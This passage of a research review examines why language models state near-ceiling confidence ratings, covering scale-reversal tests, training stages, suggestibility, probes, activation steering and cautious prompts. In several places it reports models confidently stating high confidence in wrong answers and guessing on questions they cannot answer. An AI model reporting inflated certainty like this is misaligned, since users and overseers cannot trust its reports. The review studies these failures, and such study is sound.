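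The most common confidence value also differs between models. Qwen3-235B wrote 95 most often, but Qwen3-30B, from the same developer and generation, wrote 100. Much the same numbers are probably most common across large collections of training text, so something else must influence which round number a model writes most often.

Changing the numbers doesn't necessarily remove the ceiling. Leng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10, which has no 95 or 100, and some models wrote 10 almost every time. This suggests a tendency to choose the top of the scale, not just two familiar percentages.

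The number habit and preference training could also both contribute to the ceiling. The text a model is trained on could make it much more likely to output 95 than 93, and the reward in preference training could make it more likely to output 95 than 70.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Reversing the scale, so that 0 means absolute certainty and 100 means no confidence, would separate a habit of writing 95 from a habit of claiming to be sure. A model that habitually claims to be sure should then write 0 or 5, while one that habitually writes 95 would still write it, even though it now means almost no confidence.

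Dai tried this with GPT-5.2 on the exam questions, and the M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. The result is hard to interpret because Dai reports only the M-ratio for this test, not the numbers GPT-5.2 wrote. If Dai converted the ratings back to the normal direction before calculating the M-ratio, the model must have followed the new labels, and a fixed habit of writing 95 can't explain its ratings. If Dai didn't convert them, the model must have ignored the labels.

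Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, applied the same idea to seven models that graded other models' answers. They reversed the grading scale, so that 1 instead of 5 meant excellent on a five-point scale, and converted the results back by subtracting each grade from 6. They also ran the normal scale twice, because a model may change its grade even when the prompt stays the same.

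| Model and test | Same grade in two normal runs | Same grade after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, news summaries (1–5) | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, news summaries (1–5) | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, conversations (1–10) | 95.6% | 62.3% |

If a model repeated the same number after the five-point scale was reversed, its two grades would agree only when that number was 3. GPT-5.4 and Gemma mostly followed the meaning of the scale, but the numbers also influenced them. Agreement was lower after reversal in 34 of 35 combinations of model and test, and by more than 2 points in 30. Kim and colleagues studied grades that models gave to other models' work, so the numbers could influence a model more or less when it rates its own confidence.

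Reversal alone can't identify the role of preference training, because that training could reward either a claim of certainty or the number 95 itself. The more informative experiment would compare a model saved after SFT with the same model after preference training, using both versions of the scale. In their simplest forms, the explanations predict these ratings:

| Source of the ceiling | Normal scale, after SFT | Normal scale, after preference training | Reversed scale, after SFT | Reversed scale, after preference training |
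|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number habit from text | Mostly 95 | Mostly 95 | Mostly 95 | Mostly 95 |
| Reward for claiming certainty | Varied | Mostly 95 | Varied | Mostly 5 |
| Reward for the number 95 | Varied | Mostly 95 | Varied | Mostly 95 |

Leng and colleagues' SFT models gave high confidence ratings, which is evidence against the simplest forms of both reward explanations. These ratings don't prove that the habit comes from how often numbers appear in text, because the example answers in SFT or the wording of the request could also have produced them. If an SFT model wrote 5 on the reversed scale, it would have learned to claim certainty before preference training began, and a habit of choosing the number 95 would not explain its high confidence.

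## Could other parts of training, or the questions themselves, explain it?

A habit of writing round numbers doesn't explain why the confidence ratings are so high. Other explanations that don't depend on human raters might. Models may copy confident example answers, be trained on rewards that ignore confidence, or accept whatever answer they are asked to rate. The questions may also be easy.

### Imitation of confident examples

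The people or models that write the example answers for SFT usually have the right answer, so they have little reason to give a confidence like 60 percent. The trained model then writes in the same assured way about things it doesn't know. When a user asks for a confidence rating, a high number fits that style. This could happen even if no judge preferred confident answers.

Developers can also write uncertainty into the examples. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes a method in which researchers sample a model's answers to a question and measure how often they are right. If the figure is 90 percent, the training example begins with "I'm about 90% confident". If ordinary examples cause the ceiling, examples like these should lower it without any preference data. The imitation explanation also predicts high ratings straight after SFT, before any preference training, as in Leng and colleagues'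 models.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the seven models Cacioli found at the ceiling, is a useful test because it had no preference stage of its own. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, also describes this as supervised training on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The 70-billion-parameter version is a less useful test because it started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned.

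Preference training could still have influenced the 8B model through its training examples. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes these as 600,000 long chains of reasoning and 200,000 other examples, distilled from an intermediate version of R1. R1's own training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. If human preferences shaped any of those outputs, the 8B model could have copied the result. A ceiling can therefore appear without a separate preference stage, but it might not have appeared if nobody had used preference training.

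The model's ratings also varied somewhat. It tended to state lower confidence when it reasoned longer, with a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after Cacioli adjusted for question difficulty. Zeng and colleagues found the same tendency in other reasoning models on science questions.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was also at the ceiling in Cacioli's study, but it is weaker evidence because we can tell from its name only that Mistral tuned it to follow instructions, not whether that tuning included preference training. The SFT version of Mistral 7B that Leng and colleagues used already gave very high ratings, and it is more informative because its training stage is known.

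### Rewards for correct answers only

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists two rewards for R1-Zero, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and neither depends on stated confidence.

When training rewards only correctness, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model states its confidence as 60 or 95 percent. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to raise or lower its rating. To train stated confidence, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) added a term based on the Brier score to the usual correctness reward. Without such a term, this kind of training can leave an existing ceiling in place, but the reward doesn't explain how the ceiling arose.

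The same reward does discourage a model from saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for tests that score every response as 1 or 0 and give abstentions 0. Each question has at least one response that scores 1, and the number of possible responses is finite, so at least one guess has some chance of being right. That guess's expected score equals its chance of being right, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining. On a question with four choices, the best guess has at least a 25 percent chance of being right.

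Many prominent tests use this kind of scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam among them. If abstaining earned 0.3 instead, the best strategy would be to abstain whenever the model's best guess had less than a 30 percent chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

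The proof explains why a model answers questions it should decline, but not why it reports 95 percent confidence in its answers. A model could guess and report 20 percent confidence without lowering its training reward or test score.

Zeng and colleagues compared three kinds of models. The instruct models went through SFT and then general reinforcement learning, mainly for alignment. The distilled models went through SFT on R1's outputs. The third group went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and two models in it, DeepCoder and Skywork, started from the distilled models. All answered competition maths problems and stated their confidence as a percentage. The last column shows how many questions they declined to answer on two tests of factual knowledge.

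| Model | Training | Maths: right | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then RL | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 76 |
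| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 81 |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated on maths, mainly because they got more problems right. From Qwen2.5-14B to DeepCoder, ECE fell by 54 points and accuracy rose by 46. Average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and that limit fell only from 87 to 80 percent.

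In Skywork's case, reinforcement learning probably lowered stated confidence. The model got fewer maths problems right than the distilled model it started from, but its ECE was also lower. Its average confidence could have been at most 70 percent, compared with at most 90 percent for the distilled model. Its AUROC was higher, so its ratings also became more informative. This kind of training therefore doesn't have to push ratings towards the ceiling, and may even help.

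Most of these averages are lower than a strong ceiling would produce. The prompt may have helped lower them, because its sample reply gave "80%" as the confidence rating.

The results for factual questions were less favourable. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the ECE of the 14B models was 0.625 for the instruct model, 0.719 for the distilled one and 0.705 for DeepCoder. But DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515.

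Reasoning models also declined far fewer questions, as expected if they had an incentive to guess. But the number fell with distillation, and further reinforcement learning hardly changed it. The distilled models may have learned to decline less often from R1, whose training did include reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues also tested two distilled models that started from instruct models, which declined only 43 and 78 questions.

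The extra answers were almost all wrong. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B had declined, the distilled 14B model was right 2.4 percent of the time. Its ECE was 0.718, so its average stated confidence was about 74 percent. The model was guessing confidently, but its average was well below 95 percent.

The instruct models, which had been through alignment training, declined the most questions. That counts against DeVilling's claim that preference training teaches models to invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance.

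R1-Zero could be a clearer test, because DeepSeek trained it from a base model using reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. If it stated at least 95 percent confidence on most questions, a reward for pleasing human raters couldn't be the cause, unless its base model had already learned the habit from text written by other chat models.

### Accepting whatever answer is supplied

When a user asks a model how likely an answer is, including the answer in the prompt may itself influence the estimate. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate this with a model that is uncertain about the Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan's birth year. Asked separately about 1980 and 1990, it might give each year 90 percent, although they can't both be right. They call this suggestibility and suspect it is strongest when a model has learned little about the subject.

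Wang and Stengel-Eskin found an extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had served as Mufti of Tunisia. The model answered two, but the correct answer was three. They then asked for its confidence in each whole number from 1 to 10, one at a time. It reported 100 percent confidence in eight of them and 80 percent in the other two.

Their method, DiNCo, uses such contradictions to correct the rating. It treats the stated confidence f(c) in an answer c as an underlying confidence g(c) multiplied by a bias β:

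f(c) = β · g(c).

If the candidate answers are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, their values of g must add up to 1. If β is also the same for every candidate, then β must equal the sum of the stated confidences. Dividing f(c) by this sum gives the corrected rating. In the example, the sum was 9.56 after a small adjustment for overlapping answers, so the rating for "two years" falls from 100 percent to about 10 percent. If the sum is below 1, the method leaves the rating unchanged.

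To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B use P(True) to score ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. As they had predicted, the ten scores added up to a higher total, on average, for questions the model got wrong. But some questions it got wrong had totals near zero, and many it got right had totals above 1. GPT-4.1 also had higher totals for the SimpleQA questions it got wrong.

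They then applied the correction to written percentages:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.791 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.731 | 0.787 |

AUROC rose in all four models, so a model's confidence in rival answers helps show when its own answer is wrong. But three models were still badly calibrated. Either much of their overconfidence has another cause, or the lists of rivals left out too many plausible answers.

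Suggestibility could come from preference training. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think it plausible that a model tuned to suit users would accept a claim it can't refute. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rate its confidence in rival answers before and after preference training. The total of those ratings should rise after preference training if that stage causes suggestibility, but should already be high if the cause is earlier.

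In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) propose nearly the opposite explanation, that the model hardly takes its answer into account when rating its confidence. They sampled up to 30 different answers to each trivia question and recorded the probabilities Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to every possible rating after each answer. They compared these sets of probabilities in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets are identical and at most 0.693. The divergence was close to 0 for most pairs of answers, but much higher for a minority.

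They also replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens, and the ratings they report for Llama and Mistral 7B stayed high. Suggestibility doesn't explain this result, because the models had no answer to accept. But models don't ignore answers completely. Kim and Kang found low ratings for answers taken from a different question, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also concludes that the rating reflects how well the answer fits the question.

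Seo and colleagues call this independence from the answer a primary cause of overconfidence. But a ceiling with any other cause would produce the same pattern, because a model that rates every answer 9 out of 9 has zero divergence. Ignoring the answer also doesn't explain why the ratings are high, since a model that used only the question could still give 60 percent for a hard one.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned models on pairs of correct and wrong answers to the same trivia question. One part of the loss rewarded the model for rating the two answers differently, but didn't specify which should be higher. Training Gemma only to reproduce the correct answers left its ECE at 0.230 and its Brier score at 0.256. Adding the rating part of the loss lowered them to 0.086 and 0.167.

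Gemma got about 71 percent of these questions right. At that accuracy, the best Brier score for a constant rating is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.206. A score of 0.167 therefore means the new ratings were usually higher for correct answers. So Gemma could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, even though its usual ratings didn't show it.

The full method also specifies that the correct answer should have the higher rating. It raised AUROC on trivia from 0.527 to 0.774 for Gemma, from 0.562 to 0.770 for Llama and from 0.516 to 0.747 for Mistral. These gains don't prove that ignoring the answer caused the original problem, because training directly on right and wrong answers could correct a ceiling whatever its cause.

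### Easy questions

Perhaps the ceiling just means that the questions were easy and the models were right to be so confident.

Cacioli's figures rule this out for most of the models. In six of the seven, more than 87 percent of ratings were 95 or above. If those ratings were calibrated, at least 95 percent of those answers would be right, and overall accuracy would be at least 0.87 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, even if all the other answers were wrong. But most of the models got only 59 to 76 percent right.

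The same calculation gives the largest share of answers that could deserve a rating of 95. If a model gets 75 percent of its answers right, that share is at most 0.75 / 0.95, or 79 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, it is at most 63 percent. These limits assume that all the remaining answers are wrong. If 30 percent of them are right, the limits fall to 69 and 46 percent.

If easy questions were the cause, stated confidence should also fall on harder ones, while a habit from preference training would persist. Seo and colleagues' results before fine-tuning allow a direct comparison. They report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and adding it to accuracy gives the average stated confidence:

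| Model | Questions | Right | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 75.0% | 91.6% | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exams (MMLU) | 66.9% | 93.6% | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logic (LogiQA) | 39.0% | 92.3% | 0.505 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trivia | 70.7% | 92.5% | 0.527 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Exams (MMLU) | 72.2% | 93.2% | 0.501 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logic (LogiQA) | 52.8% | 91.8% | 0.509 |

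Llama's accuracy was 36 points lower on logic than on trivia, but its stated confidence was slightly higher. Half of the confidence ratings used letters, with A counting as 90 percent, and half used digits, with 9 counting as 100. The highest possible average was therefore 95, so both models must have given the top rating to most questions, including the hard ones.

Easy questions explain why a model at the ceiling can look well calibrated. On the SciQ science questions, the models generally got more than 90 percent right. Llama's ECE was 0.037 and Gemma's was 0.049, yet their AUROCs were 0.520 and 0.503. After fine-tuning, Gemma's AUROC rose to 0.726, but its ECE also rose, to 0.142.

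### Which explanations fit together

Imitation and preference training can both contribute to the ceiling. SFT could make high ratings likely, and a reward for sounding sure could then make them even more likely. Rewards based only on correctness can leave both effects in place, because they don't penalise a high rating that a model has already learned. Suggestibility can also add to the effect, whether it comes from preference training or an earlier stage.

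Suggestibility and independence from the answer can't both fully explain the same rating, because a rating that doesn't depend on the answer can't be swayed by it. But the two explanations could apply to different models or prompts, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked about each candidate answer in a new prompt, while Seo and colleagues had the model answer and rate itself in a single reply.

The high confidence ratings from SFT models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are hard to explain if preference training is the only cause, unless these models learned to give them from other models' answers. Easy questions can't be the main cause, because the ratings stay just as high when the questions are hard.

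## Do models hold a better estimate inside than the one they state?

A model that states 95 percent confidence in almost every answer may still process its right and wrong answers differently. If those internal differences are enough to estimate whether an answer is right, the ceiling is a reporting problem, and a prompt might in principle bring the stated number closer to that estimate. Otherwise, a prompt can still make the model state lower or more varied numbers, but they won't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

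Finding an intact internal estimate wouldn't show which training stage caused the ceiling. Preference training could produce a ceiling and leave the estimate intact, as the earlier imaginary example of an easy and a hard question showed, but so could SFT on confident examples.

Seo and colleagues' fine-tuning made Gemma 2 9B's confidence ratings much more informative, which is some reason to think models hold a better estimate than the one they state. But the training used answers marked right or wrong, so Gemma may have learned part of the skill from those marks.

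### Reading an estimate from activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which later layers build on. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from this list. Researchers record the activations h for many questions, check which answers were right, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

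P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They then test the formula on questions they left out of the fitting. The weights define a direction: moving the activations along it raises the estimate, and moving them at right angles to it changes nothing.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, find that models encode accuracy and stated confidence in directions at right angles to each other. This would be expected if models held an internal estimate but stated a number that depended on something else. It doesn't prove that they do, because values along two such directions can still rise and fall together across questions.

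A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from activations at places in the text where altering those activations did not change the rating. A probe that predicts correctness fairly well may still do no better than the model's stated confidence, so both need to be tested on the same answers.

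Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B SimpleQA questions rewritten with four choices each and probed its activations at the last token before the answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence did worse than token probability. All three are weak predictors, and the probe results give no sign of a much better internal estimate.

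However, the probe read the activations before Gemma had committed to an answer, and a probe placed after the answer might do better. On ordinary trivia questions, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma's stated confidence and 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens, so stated confidence was only slightly worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

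### Where Gemma forms its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* also traces when a confidence rating forms. The prompt gave Gemma a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after the answer can't depend on the later request for a rating. If the rating is already present there, Gemma must have computed it before it processed the request.

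The researchers tested this with activation steering, which alters a model's activations. They took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it at a single place. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon, where Gemma is about to write the rating, had its strongest effect later, in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token just after the line break had no effect.

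The effect of steering might have come only from disturbing the model, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions. Replacing a high-confidence question's line-break activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence rating, but a swap between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect.

The route from the line break to the rating is less certain. When the researchers used a very short prompt and stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, the rating changed in about 21 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent in a control. Stopping the colon from drawing directly on the question and the answer changed the rating no more often than the control did. With the full prompt, however, blocking the line break also made no difference. The researchers attribute this to the hundred or more tokens in between, which offered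 other routes.

Gemma stores more at the line break than the token probability of the answer. Six measures of token probability together explained 10 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the activations explained another 38 percent. The paper concludes that Gemma makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the 38 percent is variation in the ratings, not in correctness, and the ratings were slightly worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong, so some of what the activations add could be bias.

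These results matter for prompting because a request made after the answer can change only how the model reports what it has stored, while an instruction placed before the question could also change what it stores. But Gemma 3 27B is far from the ceiling. With this prompt it used low confidence classes as well as high ones, and its ECE was 0.12. A model that writes 95 every time might store an equally good evaluation and fail to report it, or it might store nothing useful.

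### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model has an internal estimate that differs from the confidence it states, that estimate might still affect its behavior. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 of the four-choice questions without the option to abstain and got 63.7 percent right. In a second run, it could abstain by choosing a fifth option, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6 percent.

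The model's token probabilities from the first run predicted when it would abstain. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor tested. Stated confidence, collected separately, also helped predict abstention after accounting for token probability. The same was true of Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The analysis left out a Llama model that abstained only 4 percent of the time. So the written rating isn't just a stock phrase, but reflects something that influences the model's other choices.

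Yet GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to abstain on. Abstaining cut its wrong answers by 63 percent, from 363 to 134, but also cut its correct answers by 53 percent, from 637 to 300. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate questions that Kumaran and colleagues used for calibration, so a rule that abstained whenever the token probability was low should have removed far more errors for the same loss of correct answers.

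GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did, so the model held a better estimate than the one it stated. Gemma's token probabilities reached only 0.62 on the same kind of questions, so there is much less information to recover from them.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma's activations to test for cause and effect. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in token probability from abstaining to the real answers. Part of this follows from the design, because they built the steering direction from questions that differed in how strongly Gemma favoured its best answer over abstaining. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed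 much less, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. The direction controls how readily Gemma answers and is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

In a final test, the prompt gave the models a confidence threshold, such as 70 percent, below which they should abstain. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its token probability was 80 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions at every threshold below 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent. The original wording had, at least in part, kept Gemma from acting on its confidence.

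### The components that write high ratings

The evidence so far comes mostly from models whose stated confidence varies. Zhao and colleagues studied two small models that are badly overconfident, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models answered questions from PopQA (obscure facts), NQOpen (Google searches) and MMLU (exams), then rated each answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a copy of the conversation in which the true answer replaced the model's own. In the Henry Feilden example, "politician" would replace "architect" and every other word would stay the same. They then compared the model's leaning towards high ratings in the two versions. Their measure was

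gap = (average score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) − (average score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30),

where each score is the raw value that the output layer gives to the first token of the number, before conversion to a probability. Changes in this gap tracked changes in the written rating fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

Replacing the model's wrong answer with the true one sometimes raised the gap, sometimes lowered it and sometimes hardly changed it. Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence only in the cases where the gap fell sharply, meaning that the model had been much surer of its own mistake than of the truth. A plausible wrong answer lowered confidence about as much as the true one did, so confidence seems to have fallen because the model's own answer was replaced, whether or not the replacement was correct.

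Zhao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that caused the difference. These models consist of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. They scored each connection between these components by multiplying how much its signal differed between the two versions by how sensitive the gap was to that signal. They selected the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of 527,743 in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama. On PopQA, cutting these connections removed 79 percent of the gap in Qwen and 74 percent in Llama.

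They also ranked whole components. In Qwen, nearly all of the top ten were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, one attention head in the middle had the largest effect, and several early blocks that ranked highly had no effect when altered alone. Eight of Qwen's top ten and seven of Llama's were the same on all three question sets, so which components rank highly probably doesn't depend much on the subject. These components are also mostly different from the ones that retrieve facts. When Zhao and colleagues traced how Qwen produced its answers to the same PopQA questions, only about three of the top ten components were on both lists.

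This seems to conflict with the richer evaluation that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes in Gemma, but both findings could be right. Zhao and colleagues examined only the last position before the rating, while Gemma's evaluation forms earlier, just after the answer. A late group of components could then push the rating up from whatever the model had stored. Nobody has tested this in a single model, and a 3-billion-parameter model may not form Gemma's kind of evaluation.

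### Better ratings or just lower ones?

Zhao and colleagues then altered the ten components while the models rated all of their answers, right and wrong. For each component they calculated v, the average difference in its output between the original and the swapped version, and replaced the output h with

h − α · v,

where α sets the strength. The direction v stayed the same for every question. These are the results at the strength that gave the lowest ECE:

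| Questions | Model | α | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen 3B | 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| PopQA | Llama 3B | 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| NQOpen | Qwen 3B | 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| NQOpen | Llama 3B | 0.6 | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| MMLU | Qwen 3B | 0.6 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
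| MMLU | Llama 3B | 0.8 | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

The improvement in calibration is large, and it also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, whose ECE on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068. This is good evidence that these components push the ratings up, but much weaker evidence that the model holds a better estimate than the one it states, because anything that lowers all the ratings of a model that is usually wrong will improve its calibration.

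The Brier score helps to separate the two. If a model gives every answer the same rating, its Brier score is

(rating − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Before steering, Llama's scores on PopQA were roughly what this formula gives for a model that is right 20 to 22 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a model that gave the same well-chosen confidence rating every time would have a Brier score of 0.16 to 0.17. Llama's Brier score after steering was 0.161, so its ratings may have been almost useless for finding the wrong answers, even though its ECE was close to perfect.

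A weaker setting, with α at 0.5, looks better. Llama's ECE was higher, at 0.063, but its Brier score was 0.146, lower than any constant rating would give, so its ratings must have been somewhat higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Anyone choosing the strength by ECE alone would have picked the less informative setting.

The push went too far for Qwen at α = 0.8, where its ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170, the same values it would get by rating every answer at 0 and getting 17 percent right. At that accuracy, the best constant rating would give a Brier score of 0.141, so the 0.130 that Qwen reached at α = 0.5 implies some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On MMLU, Llama's Brier score fell by 0.023, but a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy would account for all of that (0.171² − 0.074² is about 0.024), without any improvement in telling right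 answers from wrong ones.

Even where the steered ratings help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the original ratings may have done so equally well. Steering could have worked like the conversion table for model B, which corrects the numbers without changing their order. Comparing AUROC before and after steering would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues assessed the change with ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves.

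The experiments also don't show where the habit came from. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, and Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF versions next. Preference training could have created these components' push towards high ratings, strengthened an existing one or left it unchanged. The gap they measured also compares high numbers with low ones on a normal scale, so it can't distinguish a tendency to claim certainty from a habit of writing numbers that begin with 8 or 9.

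## Can a prompt override the ceiling?

Steering a model's activations can bring its confidence ratings down from the ceiling, but most users can change only the prompt. Whether a new prompt overrides the ceiling depends on the goal, which could be to lower the ratings, spread them over more of the scale, or improve calibration or discrimination.

### Four meanings of "override"

A prompt can do one of these things without the others. Model A, the imaginary model from the first section, states 95 percent confidence in all 100 of its answers and gets 70 right. The table shows its usual ratings and three ways they might change after an instruction.

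| Ratings | Average | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 on every answer (no instruction) | 95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70 on every answer | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95 on half of the answers and 45 on the rest, at random | 70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95 on 60 answers (57 right) and 94 on 40 (13 right) | 94.6 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and the instruction makes it write 70 every time, its calibration is perfect, but a user still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. Rating a random half of the answers 95 and the other half 45 would spread the ratings out without making them more useful. Both halves would be 70 percent right, so the first would be rated 25 points too high and the second 25 points too low. A model that wrote 95 on the answers more likely to be right and 94 on the others would still be near the ceiling and badly overconfident, but checking the answers rated 94 would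 catch 27 of the 30 mistakes.

In real models too, confidence ratings can be less spread out but about as useful. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), ratings clustered much more on a few values when the scale ran from 0 to 9, but they were still about as good for deciding which answers to reject.

### Instructions to be cautious

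No one seems to have published a test of the simplest remedy, telling the model to use the full range of the scale. Labelling both ends of the scale isn't enough, because Dai did that and the ratings still clustered on round numbers.

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of telling a model to be cautious. It gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a neutral request for confidence and four variations. The "cautious" version told the model that it was making important decisions and "should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The "very cautious" version added that it should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The "confident" and "very confident" versions reversed these instructions. The table shows how each variation changed the average stated confidence on seven question sets when the model answered without reasoning first.

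| Instruction | Range of changes (points) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −14.7 to −26.0 | −19.7 |
| Cautious | 0.0 to −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Confident | −0.1 to −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Very confident | −0.7 to +5.4 | +1.9 |

An instruction can therefore lower the ratings a lot, but only the one that ordered low ratings did. The two milder instructions have opposite meanings, yet both lowered confidence by about a point. GPT-3.5 does not seem to have followed the request to avoid confident mistakes.

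On a set of object-counting questions, a very cautious prompt made GPT-3.5's confidence ratings more informative. With the neutral prompt, the model stated 100 percent confidence in answers that were right about half the time. With the cautious one, answers rated 100 were right about 90 percent of the time, and answers rated 10 about 10 percent of the time. Simply obeying an order to give low ratings wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhou, Jin and colleagues report a 29 percent increase in AUROC from about 0.50. The new value is therefore about 0.65 if the increase is relative and 0.79 if it is in percentage points. This is good evidence that a single instruction can improve discrimination, though it comes from one old model and one question set.

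The earlier imaginary example of an easy and a hard question shows how an instruction could do this without mentioning any particular question. After preference training, the model wrote 95 for both questions, although 95 was much more likely on the easy one. Suppose an instruction makes 95 ten times less likely, relative to 60 and 80, on every question. On the easy question, 95 is still the most probable number, at 59 percent, but on the hard question 80 becomes the most probable, at 66 percent. With greedy decoding, the model now gives the two questions different ratings.

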